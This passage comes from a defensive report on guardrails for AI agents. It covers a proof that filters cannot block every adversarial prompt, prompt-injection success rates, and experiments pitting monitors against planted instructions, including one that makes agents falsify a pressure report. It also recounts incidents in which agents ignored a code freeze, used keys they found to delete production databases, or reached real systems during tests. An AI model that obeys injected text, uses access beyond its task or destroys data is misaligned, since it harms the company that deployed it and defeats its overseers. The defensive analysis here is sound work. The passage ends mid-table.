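Vassilev starts with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can make a longer one by putting a harmless sentence in front of an existing one. A checker *C(T, p)* returns 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of *T* that the checker can verify.

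The next step adapts a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's later version, which is about the length of computer programs:

1. Choose a large number *n*. For an unacceptable prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true for infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
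3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker confirms *T*.
4. This program needs about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough *n*, it is much shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output that prompt, and *T* would be false for it. But the checker confirms only true statements, so the search never ends. The checker can't confirm *T* for any prompt, even though *T* is true for infinitely many.

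Vassilev concludes that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. He gives a second version of the argument for real systems, which limit prompt length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but still far larger than the number of rules and far more than anyone could test.

NIST's conclusion doesn't follow from the proof alone. The checker can't confirm a statement about the length of programs, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without any information about such programs. A single rule that blocked every prompt would be useless, but robust against all adversarial prompts. NIST's claim therefore also depends on two assumptions, that the guardrails let useful prompts through and that no finite set of rules can fully separate useful prompts from harmful ones.

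Vassilev gives informal reasons to believe this. His example is "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, academic cryptography or attack instructions. The claim is plausible, since attackers keep finding new ways to phrase a request, but it is supported more by experience with language than by Gödel.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it. But it gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, as Vassilev points out, and no estimate of how common such prompts are. Finding one might take ten tries, or more than anyone could make in a lifetime. Vassilev therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. His aim is to make attacks require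 more resources than attackers have.

Vassilev's proof doesn't cover the payment service's check, although he defines guardrails broadly enough to include network protections, approval workflows and policy engines. The proof is about classifying prompts, while the payment service compares an account number with an entry in the register, which ordinary code can do correctly for every possible input. A prompt that evades every filter can make the model request a payment to any account, but it can't make a different account number match the register entry. The attacker would still need a bug in the code, a false entry in the register or a harmful payment that the rules allow. All of these are possible, but the theorem doesn't imply any of them.

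How reliable a check can be depends on what it has to determine, not where it runs. A gateway that checks whether a letter is misleading has the same difficulty with ambiguous language as a filter on prompts. A gateway that reads a script to predict what it will do faces a related limit, because no program can make such predictions correctly for every script. A sandbox avoids that problem by checking each operation when the script attempts it.

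### How small failure rates add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
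| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the company would need a rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so it can't count on a fraudster stopping at 100.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, whereas 200 independent attempts would have been almost certain to succeed at least once.

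A company can't predict from an average failure rate how quickly its risk will grow over repeated attacks, partly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent fails half the time in two scenarios out of 100 and never fails in the rest, so its average failure rate is 1%. An attacker who tries 100 times in one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker who knows the two weak scenarios succeeds on about half of all tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore treats the success probability as varying from one request to the next.

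Attackers can also improve their attempts by learning from failed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested, although most of those defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. People can also find successful attacks by hand. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed in some attempts, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

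### Real models behind a monitor

Few experiments compare defences in the model with checks outside it on the same tasks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) does so with two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The agents had 13 tasks and 12 simulated tools for actions such as sending email, deleting files and changing the settings of industrial equipment. In the attack episodes, one tool result contained a planted instruction. Separate code then determined whether the agent had done anything the user's request didn't authorise.

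They tested four monitors outside the model. The simplest allowed only certain tools. Two others also checked the arguments, one naively and one with more care about tricks such as lookalike addresses. The task-bound monitor allowed only the specific actions that the user's request called for, and blocked outgoing messages after the agent had read confidential data. Each defence faced 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones per model:

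| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call (1.5B / 7B) | Attack succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Ordinary tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% / 42% | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Tool allowlist | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
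| Naive argument checks | 67% / 81% | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% / 81% | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 64% / 84% | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and a detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

Behind the task-bound monitor, the smaller and larger models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes respectively, but the monitor admitted it in only 1.3% (two episodes) and 7.7% (12 episodes). All 14 were in the same task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings and the planted text contained an instruction to falsify it. The monitor gave no protection against this attack because the user had asked for a report. Each model faced 12 attack episodes per task, so the larger one must have falsified the report every time. This is the industrial version of the accounts agent's misleading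 letter.

The value of the defences in the model varied much more. The warning in the prompt had no measurable effect on the smaller model but cut successful attacks on the larger one from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting and a detector together stopped every attack on the larger model, while the task-bound monitor alone let some through. But on the smaller model, spotlighting and the detector let 10% of attacks through and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50% to 37%.

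The monitor also prevented accidents. Even when nobody was attacking it, the smaller model with no defence took unauthorised actions in 40% of episodes. The task-bound monitor blocked all such actions, and the model's task completion rose from 50% to 71% because it could often continue after a mistake was blocked.

Part of the monitor's success comes from the design of the test. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor used the same list of permitted actions as the judging code, so it could hardly fail on the actions the list covered. A company has to write its own list and will leave things out. Aljumaily and colleagues also wrote all 13 tasks, used only fixed attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, and tested no leading model. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor can keep working when the model behind it fails, but weak evidence of how often a current model would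 fail.

### What Aljumaily and colleagues simulated

The other results come from a simulated model, so they depend on assumptions about how models, attackers and reviewers behave. The simulated model is more likely to follow a planted instruction when the attack is stronger. Prompt defences make this less likely, but their effect weakens as the attacker keeps trying. A "compromised" model always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in the library. A fresh human reviewer catches 90% of unauthorised actions, but this share falls with workload and repeated requests. After ten earlier requests it would be about 44%, even with no other work.

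The comparison of the monitors' code needs the fewest assumptions, because the monitors and attacks were real programs. Of 33 working variants of the attacks, the tool allowlist would admit 27, the naive argument checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The variants used tricks such as adding a recipient to a list or hiding a second command behind a permitted one. The naive and hardened checks had looked equally good in the tests with real models, because the fixed attacks in those tests never used such tricks. A company that tests its monitor only with simple attacks could also overestimate how much it blocks.

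For the whole system, the simulation gave these results:

| Defence | Persistent attacker succeeds within 25 attempts | Compromised model does something unauthorised | Compromised model does something severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt defences, with or without a detector | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tool allowlist | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Naive argument checks | 85% | 92% | 62% |
| Hardened argument checks | 31% | 62% | 8% |
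| Task-bound monitor | 8% | 23% | 0% |
| Task-bound monitor and human approval | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Human approval without a monitor | 64% | 100% | 100% |

Both rows with human approval use taint tracking, a simple form of labelling that records whether the agent has read untrusted text in the session. Once the agent has read any, even minor actions such as writing a file need approval.

Asking for approval only before severe actions added nothing to the task-bound monitor, which had already blocked the unauthorised ones. Reviewing minor actions after the agent had read untrusted text cut the average harm caused by a compromised model from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, because those actions included the false report. These reviews required about 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. When the simulated taint tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher because the monitor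 still worked.

Human approval did much worse without a monitor, because the compromised model could keep submitting requests. Even a reviewer who never tired allowed a severe action in 92.6% of episodes. The chance of an error grows with repeated attempts, so a reviewer who independently misses 10% of bad requests has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25.

An approval budget, a limit after which the system refuses further requests in an episode, reduced this problem. With no monitor, a budget of one request cut severe actions from 100% to 17.3%, but the rate was 37.4% with a budget of two and 97.8% with a budget of eight. The budget of one also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. With the task-bound monitor, a budget of one lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and reduced task completion by about half a percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions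 about the reviewer, since no person took part, but any reviewer with a fixed chance of error would be vulnerable to unlimited requests.

In the real runs, spotlighting and a detector stopped all 156 attacks on the 7B model. This contradicts the assumption that prompt defences wear down until they always fail, as they did against a persistent attacker in the simulation. An attacker who studied the detector might still get through, but the simulation assumed that attacker's 100% success rate and is not evidence for it. In a separate test on the 1.5B model, planted text that cited the document's owner succeeded in 50% of samples, while an "urgent system notice", which was assumed to be a stronger attack, succeeded in 4%.

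The task-bound monitor's limit on severe actions requires a complete policy, but neither of the two assumptions. The average harm from a compromised model rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when 20% of the rules were missing at random, and to 3.21 when 40% were missing.

### If models fail less often

People who would rely more on the model can reply that Qwen2.5-7B is a poor guide to the models a company would buy today. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against a Qwen model but failed against every closed model they tried, so some weaknesses of open models don't carry over to closed ones. The injection success rates that laboratories report for their own models have also fallen quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful injections against Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios.

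This reply is a strong argument against the claim that models will always be easy to fool, but a weaker one for making the model the boundary. Attacks change too, so a company can't assume that last year's low rate will apply to next year's attacks. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, warns in iAfrica's report that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

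Accidental errors are different, because nobody is searching for the input that causes the worst one. For these, the company needs an acceptable average error rate, as it does for its human clerks, not a guarantee against every possible prompt. If the accounts agent makes 50,000 payments a year and accidentally sends 0.01% to the wrong account, the company should expect five misdirected payments a year. It can compare the cost of those five with the cost of preventing them, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't affect that comparison.

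The Qwen results suggest that a model that causes fewer accidents isn't necessarily better at resisting attacks. With no defence, the larger model did nothing unauthorised in its 78 ordinary episodes, while the smaller one did something unauthorised in 40% of its ordinary episodes. But the larger model proposed the attacker's call more often, in 86% of attack episodes against 67%. It may have been better at following instructions, including the planted ones. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a company shouldn't treat a low error rate in ordinary work as evidence of resistance to fraud.

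Averages can also hide accidents that happen together. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the agent starts reading the wrong field as the amount, it may repeat the mistake on every invoice from that supplier until somebody notices. The yearly average might still look acceptable even if all the losses came in one week.

### What measurement would settle it

The more trials a test completes without a failure, the lower the failure rate it can rule out. Zero failures in 129 independent scenarios would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a company needs 299 clean trials to rule out a 1% failure rate at that level. By the same formula, ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

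Kaur's result also counts against dismissing all testing. When failures are common enough that a test should find some, finding none is strong evidence that the model is safe. With a 1% failure rate and 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a single failure is that it isn't. For very rare failures, a clean result from a test of feasible size is almost no evidence, so the company needs another kind.

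The trials also have to be approximately independent, which 30,000 rewordings of one trick would not be. The same problem appeared in Help Net Security's report on training data, where the larger collection of attacks probably contained less variety. Better attackers can make up for fewer trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a method that breaks an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time provides as much evidence in one trial as about 4,400 ordinary prompts. An attack that breaks both 90% of the time provides none, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

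Published injection scores were not designed to assess a particular company's risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate counts as a measurement of a system's safety at all.

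A decisive test of the accounts agent would use the company's own tools and instructions on a copy of its systems. Skilled attackers who know the defences would each get a fixed amount of time and number of emails, similar to what a real fraudster might use. The testers would count the campaigns that end in an unauthorised payment, since a fraudster needs only one success. They would run the same campaigns with the payment check on and off, and repeat the test whenever the model changed. They would test for accidental errors separately, on a large sample of legitimate invoices that includes unusual ones.

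The model could reasonably serve as the boundary if the upper estimate of losses based on such a test, including losses from undetected failures, were lower than the cost of building and running the check. That is very unlikely for the account number, because the check is one comparison with the register and the test would need thousands of emails. The company has no such comparison for misleading letters, so it would need the test to decide which letters the agent may send without a person reading them.

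## Which rules can be written so that a machine can check them?

Code can check the accounts agent's rule about account numbers because the rule is exact, but it can't check the rule about misleading letters. How much a company can enforce outside the model therefore depends on how many of its rules are exact enough for code to check, and whether someone can write them down correctly.

### Strict and fuzzy rules

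Baracaldo grades rules as well as controls. Strict rules, such as a list of forbidden words, are ones that ordinary code can apply. Fuzzy rules, such as "prevent hateful speech", need a person or a model to interpret them. For each rule, a company has to choose how firmly to enforce it and where in the system to do so. Her advice depends on the combination:

| Rule | Enforcement | Baracaldo's judgement |
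|---|---|---|
| Strict | Code | The right choice |
| Fuzzy | A model | Acceptable, because nothing firmer exists |
| Strict | A request in the prompt | A mistake if code could do the job |
| A complicated instruction | A model does it in small steps, and software checks each step and repeats it if necessary | A way to make the model's behaviour less random |

Her main example of a fuzzy rule is a ban on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, and no deterministic check for it exists. Leaving it uncontrolled could lead to deaths, so she accepts methods that only make it less likely.

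She is much more critical of "Pretty Please" enforcement, which relies on the prompt to enforce strict rules. An agent can break a rule in its prompt even when nobody is attacking it. In one experiment she cites, agents ran into ordinary errors such as a missing file, and 64.7% of those runs led to dangerous actions, such as getting round access controls. Because anyone can put any rule in a prompt, it is easy to believe that the system enforces it. She has no objection to describing the rules in the prompt to help the agent plan sensibly, as long as the company doesn't count this as enforcement. She also counts a model as a single layer of defence, however well its developer has trained it, and advises against using a model to guard itself.

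She blames the deletion of the production database on a prompt rule. Wang and colleagues trace it to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The two explanations are compatible, because the prompt prohibited changes but the agent's permissions allowed them. The missing layer was a restriction on write access to production.

### Sorting the accounts agent's rules

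Three of the accounts agent's four rules are strict, or nearly so:

| Rule | Type | Main control | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts on the supplier register | Strict | Code compares the account numbers | Payment service |
| Get approval above $10,000 | Strict | A hold until an authorised person confirms | Payment service |
| Leave production records unchanged | Strict, once the company lists the records | Read-only permissions | Database |
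| Write letters that do not mislead | Fuzzy | A guard model, with a person for doubtful drafts | Harness, before the letter goes out |

In the layered view, code enforces the rules it can, a model judges the rest, and the prompt describes all four so that the agent rarely triggers the controls. This approach doesn't depend on models becoming perfectly obedient or on code being able to express every rule. Its supporters can also adopt a better model as soon as one appears, while keeping the payment check.

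The strict rules still took some thought to write. Paying an invoice changes its record from unpaid to paid, so the company had to decide that the payment service, not the agent, would make that change. Code can confirm that an authorised person approved a payment, but not that the person read what they were approving.

### How many rules are strict?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to count. They looked at the written policies for three kinds of agent: customer service, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. For each requirement, they asked whether any of six mechanisms in ordinary code could enforce it:

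| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Most of the 93 rules need very little code to enforce. For example, a flight-booking tool can refuse to cancel a flight that has already left, but the benchmark relied on the model to follow that rule. Only five need more elaborate methods, such as tracking data or the order of actions.

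When Hong and colleagues put the requirements only in the prompt, agents violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the test. On the customer-service test, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut unsafe runs from 52% to 20%, and newer models would probably do better. But adding the code checks removed a large class of violations without lowering the share of tasks completed. The share often rose, possibly because agents tried a safer action after one was blocked.

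The 74% figure is probably too high for agents in general. The team could only analyse precisely written policies, which are rare. Of the 80 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 61% gave the agent no safety policy and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a checkable policy that applied across tasks. A language model also wrote one of the policies they analysed, the medical one. The figure is also a share of rules, not of harm, so a company could enforce three-quarters of its rules in code and still suffer most of its losses from breaches of the remaining quarter.

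The requirements that code couldn't enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned tone, and some prohibited the agent from making things up. Others set out a procedure for the conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before the trip details. The rest required common sense, for example to judge whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

### Making a fuzzy rule strict

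A company can sometimes replace a fuzzy rule with a strict one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" gets no compensation until they reply with that exact word.

The rule about misleading letters allows a better compromise, because many letters to suppliers only report the status of an invoice. For these, the company could use a fixed template that takes the invoice number, amount and status from the database. The agent would choose the invoice but write none of the text, so it could no longer tell a supplier that an unapproved payment is on its way. Letters about disputes or unusual requests would still need free text, which a guard model or a person would have to check.

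The template doesn't make the rule fully strict even for routine letters. If the status in the database is "approved" but the finance director has frozen payments for the week, the letter will be accurate but still leave the supplier expecting money.

### Permitted but wrong actions

Suppose a registered supplier sends a $6,200 invoice for goods it never delivered. The invoice meets every condition in the payment service's check and is below the approval limit, so the payment goes through. The agent and the check both work as intended. This is a permitted but wrong action, meaning one that satisfies every written rule but still does harm.

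The company can tighten the rule by requiring a purchase order and a delivery record that match the invoice. The supplier's false invoice would then fail the check, unless somebody had recorded a delivery that never happened. Each new condition makes the company depend on another record and on whoever keeps it. Some invoices have no suitable record. When a consultant bills for advice, for example, a person has to decide whether the consultant did the work.

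There is a good argument for using a model to catch problems that no written rule covers. A guard model that reads invoices might flag for a clerk one that bills an office of 40 people for 500 chairs. Nobody is likely to write a rule about chairs in advance. The model will miss some invoices like this, but the written rules would have let all of them through.

### Who writes the rules at present

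In their May 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues also examined how agent products and research proposals enforce written policies. Five of the 14 production policy layers rely on the model to comply. None of the 13 academic proposals does this, and seven use a deterministic engine. The counts are approximate, since the survey names only four of the five layers and lists eight proposals with a deterministic engine where it counts seven. They also come from public documentation, so some products may have controls that their makers don't describe.

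The difference follows from who writes the rules. The academic proposals are designed for rules written by developers, administrators, security experts or models whose work a person reviews. Products also have to accept rules from ordinary users, who write them as sentences. In the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor, users put these sentences in a text file, which the software adds to the prompt. Users can get a deterministic check by using a more rigid format, such as Claude Code's list of blocked commands, but most of the rules they want don't fit such a format.

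A machine can check the rule "never pay a supplier we're in dispute with" if the database records disputes. But an accounts manager who wrote that rule would need a programmer to turn it into a check, so she would probably get a prompt rule instead. Several research teams have tried to get a model to write such checks. Wang and colleagues found no production system that used model-written policies, though AWS Greenlight, still in preview, now drafts them.

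### Translating instructions into code

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar rules:

1. Software lists the actions and arguments that exist, using the tool descriptions.
2. A language model writes candidate rules.
3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, names that don't exist, rules that contradict each other and rules that have no effect.
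4. A second model compares the rules with the original text, and the first model revises them.

They tested the method on the medical policy that Hong and colleagues had used, which began with 88 rules. By their count, Hong's team had written code for 23 of these rules, and the translated policies covered more. They then replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through the policies. On tasks with no attacker, the policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

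Mondl and colleagues treat the high rate as a sign of broad coverage, but a policy that made the agent's job impossible would also produce a high rate. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing anything. A live agent might have complied after the first refusal, but the test used recorded runs, in which the agent couldn't respond. The team did not test whether an agent could still finish its work under the policies, so it is unclear how many of the refusals were justified.

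If the first model gets a rule wrong, Cedar's tools will catch the mistake only if it makes the rule malformed, contradictory or pointless. A rule that requires approval above $100,000 instead of $10,000 is valid Cedar, so only the second model might catch the error, and it can make mistakes too. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which translates requirements into Rego, also finds that interpreting the text and validating the result are harder than writing the code. A missing condition can give an agent far too much access. Missing rules are also common. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a research system whose model-written rules covered only 70.96% of what was needed.

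Back-translation can help find errors of meaning by turning each rule back into plain language and comparing it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested this by inserting 650 errors into correct rules, such as a wrong action or a permission turned into a prohibition. The better of two models found 94.6% of the errors, missing about 35, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the correct rules. This would leave a reviewer with a short list to read, but the mistakes a model makes by itself may be harder to spot than inserted ones.

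The accounts manager can add a check that requires no knowledge of Cedar. She can list some payments, including one of $9,999 and one of $10,001, with the verdict she expects for each, and have software run them against the new policy. This would reveal wrong limits immediately but would miss a condition that nobody thought to test.

### Learning rules from what the agent normally does

AgentGuardian avoids written instructions altogether. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, record an agent during a trial period and derive its permissions from what it did:

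1. Users run the agent on legitimate tasks while software logs each tool call.
2. The software groups similar calls and turns each group into a pattern for acceptable inputs, with a language model merging the patterns at the end. It also records limits such as normal working hours.
3. It draws a graph of which tool followed which, and treats any other order as a violation.
4. Once the trial ends, the system checks every call against the patterns, limits and graph.

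The team tried it on a research assistant and an IT support agent, learning policies from 60 runs of each. The policies caught 18 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 legitimate ones. In another six legitimate runs, the agent made something up, such as a file name, and the policies flagged it each time. That is encouraging for catching errors like the invented account number, but the test was small and some of the misleading inputs were obvious, such as a malformed email address.

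A learned rule can be too strict or too permissive. With only ten runs to learn from, the system produced a pattern for one tool that accepted any text. Even with more data, errors can be hard to see. According to its caption, one policy in the paper limits an agent to text files in two folders. As printed, though, the pattern has a third alternative that matches any name without spaces, so it would also accept `./payroll/salaries.txt`. A deterministic engine would apply the faulty pattern on every call.

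Rules can also be too narrow, because rare but valid inputs may never appear in the trial. Abaev and colleagues also assume that nothing improper happens during the trial. If a fraudulent payment went through in those weeks, the system could learn it as normal, unless somebody removed it first.

Rules learned from patterns work poorly for account numbers. A pattern broad enough to accept next month's new supplier would also accept an invented number with the right number of digits, while one that accepted only the numbers seen in the trial would reject the new supplier. The register solves this problem because a person updates it. Learned rules are more useful for limits that nobody has thought to write down, such as the order in which the agent normally uses its tools.

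### Writing a new policy for each task

The right limits on an agent can change from one request to the next. Deleting emails is fine if the user asked the agent to clear out junk, but wrong if the user asked for a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. This model reads the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as folder names, but never the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy, and the agent gets a reason for every refusal.

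They compared it with fixed policies on 20 office tasks:

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: allow no changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column mostly reflects one planted email, which asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is limited, but it shows why a single fixed policy works poorly for a general assistant.

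If the model writes the wrong policy for a task, the code still enforces it. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, and the policy allows only replies with "urgent" in the subject line, so the agent couldn't answer an urgent email headed "Server down". A policy that allows too much is more dangerous because it doesn't stop the agent. Baracaldo notes that Conseca's enforcement is deterministic but its policies are not. Developers can ask the user to approve each policy first, but that adds another approval request, and people tend to approve those.

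*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that the agent still reads untrusted text, so an attacker who takes it over could work out what the policy probably allows and combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one. Conseca would permit them all because it checks each action separately. It still has an advantage over a guard that reads everything, because the policy's author never sees the untrusted text, so a sentence planted there can't loosen the policy.

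The accounts agent has little need for per-task policies for payments, since the same rules apply every day. They would be more useful for a request such as "Deal with Northway's email". But Conseca's policy model can't read that email, and neither can CaMeL's planner. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit and expect developers to keep expert-written rules for high-risk actions.

### False refusals, upkeep and workarounds

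The hand-written checks of Hong and colleagues show that strict enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful. Those checks were narrow and written by people who understood the tools. Broader or automatically written controls, including ActPlane, CaMeL and AgentGuardian, have interfered more with legitimate work. AgentGuardian rejected 10% of legitimate runs. At that rate, an accounts agent that handled 200 legitimate invoices a day would have 20 refused.

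People respond to refusals like these by disabling or bypassing the check. Mondl and colleagues warn, based on their own field testing, that developers may switch off protection entirely if a policy is too narrow. A clerk with an angry supplier on the phone might pay through the bank's website instead, where the payment service's check doesn't apply. A slightly looser rule that staff leave in place can therefore protect the company better than a tight one they avoid.

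Rules also need upkeep. If the company starts paying in euros, the $10,000 limit must also be defined in euros. If a developer adds a refund tool, the existing payment rules may not cover it. New rules can also conflict with old ones. In Baracaldo's example, one rule bans sending emails and another requires messaging an emergency contact when a user is at risk of self-harm. Older access-control systems settle many such conflicts with fixed priorities, but she finds no established method for conflicts between a strict rule and a fuzzy one.

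Hospitals deal with urgent exceptions through "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who isn't normally theirs. The accounts department could use a similar rule for a payment that the check wrongly refuses. A named manager, who can't be the person asking for the payment, would release that one payment and record the release and the reason. If the same reason keeps appearing, somebody should correct the rule.

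## Do controls below the agent hold in real deployments?

Even a well-written rule protects a company only while the control that enforces it is in place and working. When an agent does damage, the company needs to find out whether that control was absent, misconfigured or breached. For example, the accounts agent is meant to have read-only access to the supplier register. That control is absent if the agent uses an administrator's login, misconfigured if somebody granted write access by mistake, and breached if the permission is correct but the agent gets round it through a flaw in the database software. Only a breach counts directly against the claim that controls below the agent hold whatever the agent does, because the other two are failures to set the control up properly.

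### Agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the SaaStr software conference, was building a product with an agent from Replit, a cloud coding service. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent 11 times not to change anything. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, the agent reasoned that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix and wiped the production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and the agent's login still allowed it to delete the database.

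A similar deletion at PocketOS, a startup, took nine seconds in April 2026. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus, that found a key in the company's code during a routine task, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and its backups. Smith calls it an AWS key, but Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a different company, Railway, hosted the data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly names Anthropic as Cursor's operator. Whoever issued the key, nothing limited what the agent could do with it, and no backups were kept out of the agent's reach.

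An agent on a developer's own computer can do as much damage. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who had asked Claude Code to rebuild a test folder that contained links to his live files. In 103 seconds, the clean-up deleted 48,218 files he wanted to keep, along with about 7,300 he wanted gone. It also damaged the project's version history, and he had no remote copy to restore from. An operating-system limit on deleting anything outside the test folder would probably have prevented this, because the kernel checks which file a program actually reaches.

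Large companies also give agents too much access. @IT describes an AWS engineer who asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a minor bug in a cost-reporting service. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the environment to rebuild it, which took the service down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. AWS argues more firmly than almost anyone for limits outside the agent, but evidently not all of its teams apply them.

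Backups made a large difference to the harm these mistakes caused. In November 2026 Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to update some page numbers. He recovered the files from Dropbox. A Swedish television production lost a finished season weeks before release when it vanished from the server and the backup also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Newspaper sources blamed an agent with access to the server, but the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor", so it may not have been an agent's mistake.

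None of these accounts describes an agent breaking through a working permission. The agents did what their access allowed.

### Test agents that reached real systems

Laboratories and government institutes test how well models can hack, often with some safeguards switched off so that they can measure the models' full ability. In 2026 four organisations had cases in which agents in such tests acted against real people or companies:

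| Who ran the test | Internet access they intended | Why the agents could act on real systems | State of the network control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct access | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | Breached |
| Anthropic | None | A misunderstanding with a partner left a connection open | Misconfigured |
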